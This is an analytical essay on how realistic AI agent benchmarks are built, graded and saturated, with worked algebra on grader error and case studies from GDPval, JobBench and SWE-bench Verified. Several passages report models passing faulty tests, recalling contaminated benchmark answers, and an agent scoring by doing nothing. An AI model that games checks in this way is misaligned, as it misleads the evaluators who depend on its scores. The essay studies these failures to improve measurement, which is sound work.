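To build GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations and take a professional about seven hours on average. Each has a request, often some reference files, and a deliverable such as a report or spreadsheet. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compare an AI's deliverable with a human's without being told which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they rate the AI's version as good as the human's or better.

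*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, mostly collected from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product design, architecture, animation and video games. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people compare an AI agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good.

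*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, gathered with the help of more than 250 professionals who submitted projects they had already completed. Agents do the tasks on a virtual computer with the software a professional would use. Programs do most of the grading by comparing the result with a hidden reference. Many of these programs first check a condition that the result must meet to score anything. For a machine tool's cutting path, for example, the program may check that the tool would not hit anything before measuring how closely the finished part would match the design.

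*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds on a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. It turns highly rated duties into 130 tasks across 35 occupations. The agent receives a folder of documents that may contradict each other, and a model judges its work against an average of 35.6 yes-or-no criteria. The criteria form chains, and an agent gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it.

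The OpenClaw Foundation, which develops open-source agent software, launched the ShellBench benchmark on 24 November 2026 with 100 everyday tasks. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the requests are short and that the agent has to work with a realistic clutter of emails, receipts, spreadsheets and calendar files. The article does not describe the grader, so it is difficult to tell how strict the scoring is.

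The scores are all percentages, but they measure different things:

| Benchmark | What the percentage means | Best scores |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Deliverables at least as good as a professional's | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 (October 2025); 83.0%, GPT-5.4 (March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects done at least as well as by the freelancer | 2.5%, Manus (October 2025) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks that earned full credit | 26.2%, GPT-5.5 (mid-2026); 45.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026, on a revised set of tasks) |
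| JobBench, harder half | Weighted share of criteria chains completed | 45.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 (May 2026) |
| ShellBench | Tasks completed | 62.5%, GPT-6 Astra (November 2026) |

In October 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects. Both benchmarks used people to compare the AI's work with a professional's, so the gap is probably due mostly to the tasks. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects take longer than GDPval's tasks and include far more design, audio and video. Each team also ran GPT-5 with its own scaffold, which may account for some of the gap. The 2.5% record on the Remote Labor Index is now more than a year old and is most useful as a baseline for later progress.

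GPT-5.4 shows a similar contrast. Li and colleagues give its GDPval score as 83.0%, while it scored 38.9% on the harder half of JobBench. They think GDPval provides documents that are too tidy. In a GDPval task for reporters, the agent writes an article from a prepared set of sources, whereas in the JobBench task it must first check several years of water-quality data against official guidance. The two percentages are on different scales, because GDPval compares the model with a professional, who would also make mistakes, while JobBench counts completed chains. Even a good professional might not score 100% on JobBench.

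Part of the rise to 45.9% on Agents' Last Exam seems to come from a switch to easier tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 26.2% according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) and 24.0% according to Sun and colleagues' revised paper. In July, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the benchmark's developers, reported 30.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The leaderboard then moved to a new set of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% of the 147 tasks on the old leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, and 43.4% of the 122 on the new one, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2% of the old tasks and 42.6% of the new ones. The rise from 24.0% to 38.2% on the old version is therefore a better measure of progress, and it is still a large improvement for about half a year.

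### How the grader limits the work

Even these benchmarks contain only work that their graders can assess. Agents' Last Exam explicitly requires this of its tasks. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an unsuitable task because the result can't be checked objectively. They suggest instead asking for a reproduction of an existing game with particular software, so that a program can play both versions with the same inputs and compare the maps, characters and events.

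The new task is much easier to grade, but it tests whether the agent can copy a game accurately, while the original leaves the agent to decide what would make a good game. An agent could become excellent at copying games without getting better at designing them.

The developers also send a task back for redesign if the only proposed way to grade it is to ask a model whether the result looks right. Some tasks, such as those that produce video, need a model judge, but the judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall opinion.

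Human graders can judge a wider range of results, but relying on them excludes other kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics and found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, so they had reviewers judge each result as a whole. The reviewers look at the results in a web browser, and the benchmark leaves out back-end development, which is work on the parts of a website that users never see, even though back-end code is some of the easiest work to check with automatic tests. It also leaves out search engine optimisation, because a website's ranking takes time to change. The final benchmark covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work.

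Grading time is another limit. A GDPval comparison takes an expert more than an hour. For its main results, OpenAI collected three deliverables from each model for each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade each deliverable. That comes to 1,980 comparisons per model, or at least 2,000 hours of expert time, which probably explains why OpenAI didn't grade all 1,320 tasks this way. Automatic grading would allow a bigger benchmark, but only for results that a program can check.

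JobBench's criteria must be precise enough that two graders could not reasonably disagree about them. This makes marking more consistent, but it largely excludes work whose quality is a matter of judgment, such as a strategy memo that one director likes and another doesn't. Li and colleagues also kept a task only if several agents, over repeated attempts, had together met more than 90% of its requirements. This removes impossible or badly written criteria, but it may also remove good tasks that current agents cannot do at all, which would make agents look better than they are.

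Almost all benchmarks leave out working with other people. GDPval excludes tasks that involve communication between people, extensive unwritten knowledge or a company's own software. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring and project management. Agents' Last Exam covers all 55 fields in its classification, but its developers drew up that classification, and the new public version has only two legal tasks. Even a task from a real legal project doesn't test whether an agent can calm an anxious client or find out what the client wants.

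### Do low scores mean that agents are not useful?

A low score can mislead as much as a high one. PYMNTS reported in a headline that agents fail three out of four real job tasks, but that figure treats a task as failed unless everything in it is right. On the new version of Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of tasks but averaged 77.4% with partial credit. If the tasks it passed count as 100%, the ones it failed averaged about 58%.

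The usefulness of a result that earns 58% credit depends on the task. Someone who sees that one part of a 3D model is too short may be able to fix it in minutes. A legal fee calculation with a wrong total is much less useful, because the reader may have to redo all of it to find the mistake. Partial credit can therefore overstate how useful an agent is, and a strict pass rate can understate it.

JobBench's chains are similarly strict. If an agent meets each criterion 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes a chain of three criteria 73% of the time and a chain of five 59%. This strictness is reasonable when each step depends on the one before, but a reader who needs just one of the facts may find the work more useful than the score suggests.

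Sun and colleagues divided their public tasks into three groups. The hardest tasks, on which most agents scored zero, form the "Last-Exam" group. The near-zero scores on that group partly reflect how the researchers chose it. They show that there is still plenty the agents can't do, but not how often such tasks come up in a normal week.

GPT-5's work on GDPval tasks was often usable even when experts preferred the human's. OpenAI asked other experts how bad GPT-5's version was in those cases, and the most common answer was that it was acceptable but not as good as the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". In 23%, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version.

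Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the model first. In their simplest scenario, the professional reviews the model's work, uses it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the task from scratch. The expected time is:

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Professionals working alone would take 404 minutes per task on average, and reviewing the model's output takes 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. If the professional reviews each output and redoes the task when the model loses, the average total is about 360 minutes. This saves around 44 minutes per task, even though the model loses most of the comparisons.

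In this scenario, trying the model saves time whenever w is greater than (M + R)/H, which is about 28% for GPT-5. The threshold depends on the job and rises if checking is slow. The calculation probably underestimates the benefit in one respect, because a professional can often repair a weak draft instead of throwing it away. But it leaves out the harm from a serious mistake that the reviewer misses, which in medicine or law could outweigh many hours saved.

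Some failures are also easy to fix. Over half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. OpenAI added instructions to check the layout and avoid unusual characters, which eliminated the squares and raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. On ShellBench, 51% of failures involved leaving out information, and in 87% of those cases the agent had already found what it needed. A user could ask for the missing information, but one who doesn't know what to expect may never notice the omission.

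Experts rated 89% of GDPval's tasks as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. OpenAI also tested shorter prompts, averaging 42% of the original length, that left out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these and had trouble working out what it needed, which shows that it relied on detailed instructions. An employee given the same short request could usually ask a colleague, but GDPval's agents have to finish without asking anyone, so the experiment does not show how well GPT-5 would do in an office where it could ask questions.

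These points don't explain all of the low scores, because some of the work would be unacceptable under any reasonable grading. Mazeika and colleagues found missing parts or other signs of incomplete work in 35.7% of the deliverables and corrupted files in 17.6%. The failures included a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

### Collecting unclear tasks from finished work

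A better sample of unclear work would need tasks that are realistic and not too expensive to grade. One proposal is to collect them from engineers and researchers as they do their normal jobs. It works like this:

1. Before starting a piece of work, the engineer saves a copy of the project and writes a short note about what they want to achieve.
2. The engineer does the work as usual and saves the finished version.
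3. A language model uses the note and the finished work to write fuller instructions for an agent, along with conditions for a model judge. The engineer checks both.
4. An agent attempts the task from the saved starting point. The model judge grades the result, or the engineer decides whether it could have replaced their own work.

The main advantage is that the engineer already knows which solutions they rejected and what the result needs to do, so they can judge another solution much faster than a stranger could. The proposal estimates that grading would take less than 5% of the time it took to create the task, so 20 gradings would take less time than creating it did. Clear failures would be faster to grade than borderline results.

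The engineer would also learn what current agents can do in their own job, which may be a better reason to take part than helping to build a benchmark.

However, the third step could make the task clearer than it originally was. Suppose the original note says "make the results page less confusing", and the engineer discovers while working that users were misreading one chart. If the model includes this discovery in the instructions, the agent no longer has to make it. Giving some agents the original note and others the fuller instructions would show how much the extra detail helps, much as OpenAI did with its shorter prompts.

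The engineer may also prefer solutions that look like their own. A second reviewer could reduce that bias, but would have to spend time learning the background, and the proposal was meant to save that time. The proposal would still not work for some tasks. The engineer can say immediately whether a new results page is less confusing to them, but a person who has just finished a strategy document usually doesn't yet know whether the strategy was good.

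## How accurately can open-ended work be graded?

Realistic tasks are of little use if nobody can tell how well an agent did them. Experts, rubrics and model judges all produce grading errors, and simple algebra shows how these errors distort a score.

### Experts

In a typical study, two or more experts grade the same outputs separately, without knowing who produced them. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs they give the same grade. But even experts who graded at random would sometimes agree.

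Suppose two directors each read the same 100 strategy memos. Each accepts 80 and rejects 20, and they give the same verdict on 80 of the memos. If they had handed out these verdicts at random, both would have accepted a memo 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would have rejected it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). They would have agreed on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

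κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale but also works with more than two graders, missing grades, and ordered ratings, where a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) follows a common convention that grades with an alpha of 0.80 or more are reliable and those below 0.67 are unreliable.

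Correcting for chance can make agreement between graders look much lower. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), at least two of three experts gave the same answer to 92% of multiple-choice questions, yet alpha was only 0.34. The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because at least two of three people always agree on a question with two options. Alpha can also understate agreement when one grade is rare. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) points out that with only 100 texts and few positive labels, changing a single label can change alpha a lot. Both measures have flaws, so it is best to publish both, but many researchers publish neither. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) examined 55 papers on AI evaluation and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban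 picked the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share across the field may be different.

How well experts agree depends on what they judge. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), three experts graded answers to questions about software. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.84 for correctness but 0.32 for clarity.

Expert graders can agree poorly even when the stakes are high. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used the same eight-factor rubric to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for numerical ratings, was between 0.09 and 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. On one factor, alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.20, which is worse than chance. The psychiatrists disagreed most about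 responses on suicide and self-harm.

In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent reason for their ratings. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. Hiring more psychiatrists would make the average rating steadier but wouldn't settle which approach is right. If one gives a response 2 out of 5 and another gives it 5, the average of 3.5 matches neither one's view. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is.

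Experts agreed more often on GDPval's professional tasks, but agreement was still modest. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each comparison as 1 if the expert preferred the AI's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and found that pairs of experts agreed 70.8% of the time. If wins and losses were equally common and there were no ties, random verdicts would agree half the time, so 70.8% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42. Experts agreed more about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's, so grading may get harder as agents improve. Software maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had merged, which also suggests that expert verdicts vary.

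### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one large judgment with many small ones. The score is the weight of the items passed divided by the total weight of all items. JobBench uses this formula, where each item is a chain of criteria. Li and colleagues insisted on precise criteria because they found that ambiguous wording was the main reason model judges disagreed about the same answer.

Graders can agree almost perfectly on small factual questions. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, human graders agreed with each other on 99.8% of yes-or-no checks, which covered things such as calculated values, required fields and formatting rules. A model judge agreed with the human graders on 96.2%, with a kappa of 0.91.

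A rubric can miss how the parts of a piece of work fit together. Suppose a rubric for a strategy memo has 20 equally weighted items. A memo meets 19 of them, including naming the competitors and estimating the costs, but it recommends entering a market that its own figures show is shrinking. It scores 95%, even though a director would reject it. Adding up the items treats each one as valuable on its own, but good cost estimates are of little use in a memo with the wrong recommendation.

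The writer could withhold all points unless the recommendation is sound, as FrontierCode does with its blockers. But someone would still have to decide whether it is sound, and the directors may disagree about that as much as before.

Experts may not judge the items separately. Jafari and colleagues found that the psychiatrists in their study relied more on an overall sense of risk than on fine distinctions between the eight factors, so eight ratings of one response may contain much less information than eight independent judgments.

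Graders can accept a rubric and still disagree on the grade. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders found all the automatically written rubrics acceptable or mainly acceptable. Yet a model judge using them came within ten percentage points of a human's score in only 40% of cases. Two humans came that close to each other's scores in 46.7%.

In Caban's survey, raters also agreed more on factual questions than on interpretive ones. Caban and three AI models each classified the 55 papers. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.83 on which statistic a paper reported, which is printed in the paper, but 0.54 on whether that statistic suited the study. Agreement on a rubric may therefore be high because the rubric leaves out interpretive questions.

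### Model judges

A model judge receives the task, the output and usually some criteria or a reference answer. It grades one output at a time or picks the better of two. Evaluators test the judge by comparing its judgments with those of experts on a sample of those outputs.

On GDPval, a judge based on GPT-5 agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less than experts agreed with each other. The gap looks larger when measured by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Under the same rough assumptions as before, kappa would be 0.31 for the judge and 0.42 for the experts. Caban reports a wider gap in Gurram's study of tool-using agents, where two people had a kappa of 0.84 with each other, a GPT-4o-mini judge reached 0.57, and a panel of three models reached 0.43. A program that searched the answers for expected words reached 0.05, barely better than chance.

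Disagreement with experts matters more when it leans in one direction. Researchers have measured several such biases.

AI models used as judges can rank their own answers higher than other models do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. This bias appeared in all eight models, with or without a rubric.

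Because the comparison holds the answer fixed, a model can't appear biased just by writing good answers. It could still appear biased if it favors the same qualities, such as brevity, when it writes and when it judges. Whatever the cause, the choice of judge affects which model ranks first.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used older open models and found that AI judges gave answers from their own model family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did, with an average of 6.7 points. Eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of an AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard snapshot were smaller than that average. Familiarity may be part of the cause, since judges tended to favour text that was more predictable to them. Adjusting for this reduced the measured family effect by 61%.

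Not all models favor their own answers when grading. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the quality warranted, but Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign of this bias in its panel of leading models.

The order in which answers appear can change a judge's verdict. Awuni and colleagues showed each pair of answers twice, swapping the order, and in 55.4% of pairs the judge picked a different winner the second time. Random choices would differ only half the time, so noise alone can't explain this. The judges were mostly picking whichever answer came first. Averaging the two orders removes this effect, but it also turns every reversed verdict into a tie, which hides any real difference between those answers.

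Ansari and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long medical answers kept their high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. A judge biased toward length would reward an agent for padding its reports.

There is limited evidence that a confident style sways graders. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) warns that people who vote on AI answers may favour long, assertive ones over accurate ones, but it does not measure the effect. An AI grader trained to match these votes could pick up the same preference.

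### The case for model judges

Model judges are far cheaper than experts, who spent at least 2,000 hours grading each model for GDPval's main results. Li and colleagues graded a full run of JobBench with Grok 4.1 Fast for about $2. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 would have cost around 20 times as much, and the two judges' scores differed by less than 1%. At these prices, evaluators can test many more tasks and repeat the test whenever a model changes.

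Judges can also be very consistent. Caban asked each of the three models five times which statistic a paper reported, and each gave the same answer at least 95% of the time. But consistency seems to depend on the question. Caban cites work by Haldar and Hockenmaier in which judges of open-ended writing often contradicted their own earlier ratings.

The best argument for model judges is that experts also disagree with each other. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations about conflict resolution and project management. Pairs of experts had kappas between 0.45 and 0.64, and a model judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, three graders fully agreed on only three of 20 statements, but a model judge ranked the statements in much the same order as the graders' average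 scores did. Averaging partly cancels out individual graders' quirks, so the average is easier to match than any single grader.

A judge can estimate an overall rate accurately even when some of its individual verdicts are wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge made 24 errors, but its eight false positives offset half of its 16 false negatives, so the overall rate was off by only four percentage points. Such a judge is accurate enough for a benchmark score, but not for deciding whether to send a particular memo to a client.

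Averaging many grades cancels errors only when the errors point in different directions. Experts' preferences vary, but a single AI judge's preference for long answers affects all its verdicts. Grading more tasks makes the score more precise without removing that bias. A panel of judges from different companies can reduce the bias towards models from a judge's own family, but the panel may still favour long answers if all its members do.

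### How grader error changes a score

Let p be the true share of acceptable work, s the share of good work that the grader passes, and f the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of bad work that it passes. Passing outputs come from two sources. Good work that passes makes up s × p of the total, and bad work that passes makes up f × (1 − p). The score q is their sum:

q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose a grader passes 95% of good memos and 30% of bad ones. If an agent improves so that its share of good memos rises from 30% to 40%, the score changes as follows:

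- Before: 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 49.5%
- After: 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 56%

The grader makes the agent look much better than it is, but it understates the agent's improvement. When s and f stay fixed, the measured gain is the real gain multiplied by s − f, here 0.65, so a ten-point gain appears as 6.5 points. A generous grader with fixed s and f therefore can't explain why benchmarks would exaggerate progress.

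A change in f can. If the agent still produces 30% good memos, but its bad ones become more convincing and f rises to 0.45, the score is:

0.95 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.70 = 60%

This rise is bigger than the one the real improvement produced, even though the work is no better. It could happen if a new model writes longer or more polished memos that give the same bad advice.

### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for p gives a correction:

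p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The correction converts the scores of 49.5% and 56% to the true 30% and 40%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to model judges.

To estimate s and f, evaluators have people grade a sample of the outputs that the judge graded. The estimate of s is the share of human-approved outputs that the judge passed, and the estimate of f is the share of human-rejected outputs that it passed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method to check GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of items from different reviews of a paper were similar. The model accepted 61 of 70 similar pairs, so s was 0.871, and three of 94 dissimilar pairs, so f was 0.032.

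The human-graded sample has to be fairly large. If people grade 100 good and 100 bad memos in the memo example, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% margin of error of about ten points either way, even if the judge has graded so many other memos that their number adds no uncertainty. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 780 human-graded memos. Most of the uncertainty comes from f, so it helps to include more bad memos than good ones. Very small samples can produce impossible results. In the study of recommenders, one dataset had only three examples of one label, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero.

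The correction also assumes that people can agree on which outputs are good. If Jafari's psychiatrists supplied the human grades, each would produce different values of s, f and p.

### When a new model makes new kinds of error

Estimating s and f once and reusing them for later models saves expensive human grading, but it works only if the share of good work is all that changes between models. If a new model makes errors that the judge is worse at catching, the old estimates will be wrong.

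Suppose the old agent's bad memos mostly contained arithmetic mistakes, which the judge often noticed. The new agent gets the arithmetic right but starts from false assumptions about the market, and f rises from 0.30 to 0.45. An evaluator who still uses 0.30 would correct the new score of 60% to:

(0.60 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 46%

The true share is still 30%, so the 10.5-point gain in the raw score was false, and the correction increased it to 16 points. Dividing by s − f enlarges any error in the rates, most of all when the judge is weak and s − f is small.

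Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed that correcting a judge's scores with one pair of error rates shared by both models can rank them in the wrong order. Fiedler used exam questions with known answers, so both models' true accuracy was known. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge based on Mistral Large scored Gemma 3 12.7 points lower. After correction with the shared error rates, Gemma 3 was 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, it was about 22 points behind after correction.

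The judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma 3. For the Mistral judge, s − f was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3. Estimating separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful. Another method starts from a human-graded sample of each model's answers and uses the judge's verdicts only to make that estimate more precise. It correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated the lead, at about 14 points.

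Fiedler recommends reporting s and f for every model in a comparison, and making a weaker claim when they differ a lot between models. This requires people to grade some of each new model's work, which gives up part of the saving from using a judge. Even similar rates don't guarantee an accurate comparison. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference between the judge's error rates for the two models, but the shared correction still produced a gap of six to nine points between models that were practically equal.

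### Do errors multiply?

Grading is only one source of error in a benchmark. Caban proposes that errors from different stages compound:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is the validity of the tasks, V₂ is how well simulated users match real ones, and V₃ is the validity of the grading. Each runs from 0 to 1. If a benchmark loses 30% of its validity from its tasks, 20% from its simulated users and 25% from its grading, its overall validity under the formula is at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42%.

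The formula makes some sense, because perfect grading can't make up for unrealistic tasks, and if each stage added independent random noise, it would roughly multiply the correlation between scores and real ability by a fraction. But Caban calls the formula a conceptual model and does not claim to have proved it.

Caban also could not calculate V_total for any of the benchmarks in the paper. V₁ compares a benchmark's tasks with an ideal set that nobody can observe, so Caban estimated V₁ from published flaws. V₃ is a measure of agreement such as kappa or alpha, which needs at least two graders. SWE-bench and two of the other benchmarks use a fixed program, which always gives the same answer the same grade but can still be wrong. For example, a program that looks for the word "Paris" will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as an answer to a question about the capital of France. The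 fourth benchmark, WebArena, uses a model judge for some tasks, but nobody has published a comparison of that judge with people.

The estimates Caban does give are rough. For τ-bench, in which an agent serves customers played by another model, Caban sets V₁ at 0.62 because an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, then applies that figure to the retail tasks. For SWE-bench, Caban sets V₁ at 0.59 because adding tests changed 41% of the leaderboard. That change reflects a fault in the grading rather than in the tasks.

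Caban's formula also doesn't show how wrong a benchmark score is. In the earlier example, 90% of the benchmark's tasks were clear, but only half of the job's were. Caban defines V₁ as one minus the difference between the two mixes, so V₁ is 0.6 here. If an agent completes 80% of clear tasks and 40% of unclear ones, the benchmark overstates its success in the job by 16 percentage points. If it completes 80% of both, the benchmark is exactly right, but V₁ is still 0.6.

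V₃ has a similar problem. The memo grader with s = 0.95 and f = 0.30 has a kappa of 0.55 when 30% of the memos are good, but 0.18 when only 5% are. The formula would therefore cut the benchmark's validity by two thirds, even though the grader is no worse at recognising good memos or bad ones.

Measuring how much each error changes the score is more useful. For example, Caban cites a study in which Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real people on τ-bench's retail tasks. Changing the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Agents did worse with simulated customers than with real people on hard tasks, and better on moderately difficult ones.

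## What does a benchmark still show when scores near the top?

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Faulty tasks and grading errors matter more as scores rise, because a strong agent has few real failures left.

### Small leads and faulty tasks

Suppose an agent solves 95% of 500 tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of a larger pool, the score has a standard error of:

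√(0.95 × 0.05 / 500) ≈ 1.0 percentage point

The difference between two independent scores near 95% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, √2 times that of a single score. One agent would need to lead by about 2.7 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Agents normally attempt the same tasks, so comparing them task by task can be more precise, but that requires the results for each task, not just totals.

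The final leaderboard on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, dated 1 September 2026, has seven models between 95.0% and 97.0%. Vals AI, a company that tests models, no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. Claude Opus 5 ranks first, having solved three more tasks than DeepSeek V4 Pro. But on the 42 tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours, Claude Opus 5 solved 90% and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all of them.

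A small lead can still be valuable to a user. An agent that solves 97% of tasks fails 40% less often than one that solves 95%. A benchmark would need about 1,500 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Larger gaps in scores are still informative, and so are costs. On the same leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 93.0% of the tasks at $0.04 each, while Claude Opus 5 cost $1.29 per task. A buyer could use these results to rule out weak models and find cheap ones that score nearly as high as the best.

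Faulty tasks put a ceiling on the score. In the formula for grader error, q = s·p + f·(1 − p), a perfect solver has p = 1, so it scores s, the share of good work that the grader passes. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect solver scores about 95%. A model that scores 99% must have matched most of the wrong keys, which suggests that it has seen them. It could also have made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the keys, so a score above the ceiling is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model has seen the keys.

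The ceiling can be much lower than 95%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. An agent that solved every sound task and failed every faulty one would score 52% on the full set and 100% on the 26 sound tasks. Faults can also raise a score, as they did for the agent that passed airline tasks by doing nothing. Removing the faulty tasks makes the score fairer but noisier. For an agent that solves 80% of tasks, the standard error rises from 5.7 percentage points with 50 tasks to 7.8 with 26.

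### Three benchmark histories

| Benchmark | Early score | Recent best score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% (August 2024) | 97.0% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026, on revised problems) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (November 2026) |

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

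In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test for the code checker pylint imported a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned, so a working fix with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work beyond what the task described. A SymPy task described one bug, but its tests came from a patch that fixed three.

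The audit deliberately examined difficult tasks, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, no model could honestly score above about 84%. But Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks on Vals AI's leaderboard, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82.

Contamination probably explains some of this. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced parts of some original fixes or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's identification number, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word. GPT-5 had the answers while it asked questions, so for the clearest cases OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

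Such recall can help a model pass a faulty test. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the description did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. An experienced Django developer might know that too, so passing the test does not necessarily mean a model has memorised the benchmark. OpenAI's examples show that models had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to their scores.

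Evaluators can stop an agent from looking up the answers during a test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that its version blocks internet access and deletes the project's later history, which contains the human fix. These steps don't stop a model from using answers it learned in training.

The tests are also too lenient in places. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which dropped it to fifth place. In one task, the original tests tried only text passwords, so 25 patches that couldn't handle other kinds of input had passed.

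OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. But SWE-bench Pro seems to have more tests that require details the task doesn't state. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two model judges to look for such tests and flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro. On tasks already labeled faulty or sound, the judges caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Corrected for those error rates, the estimates are about 22% and 36%.

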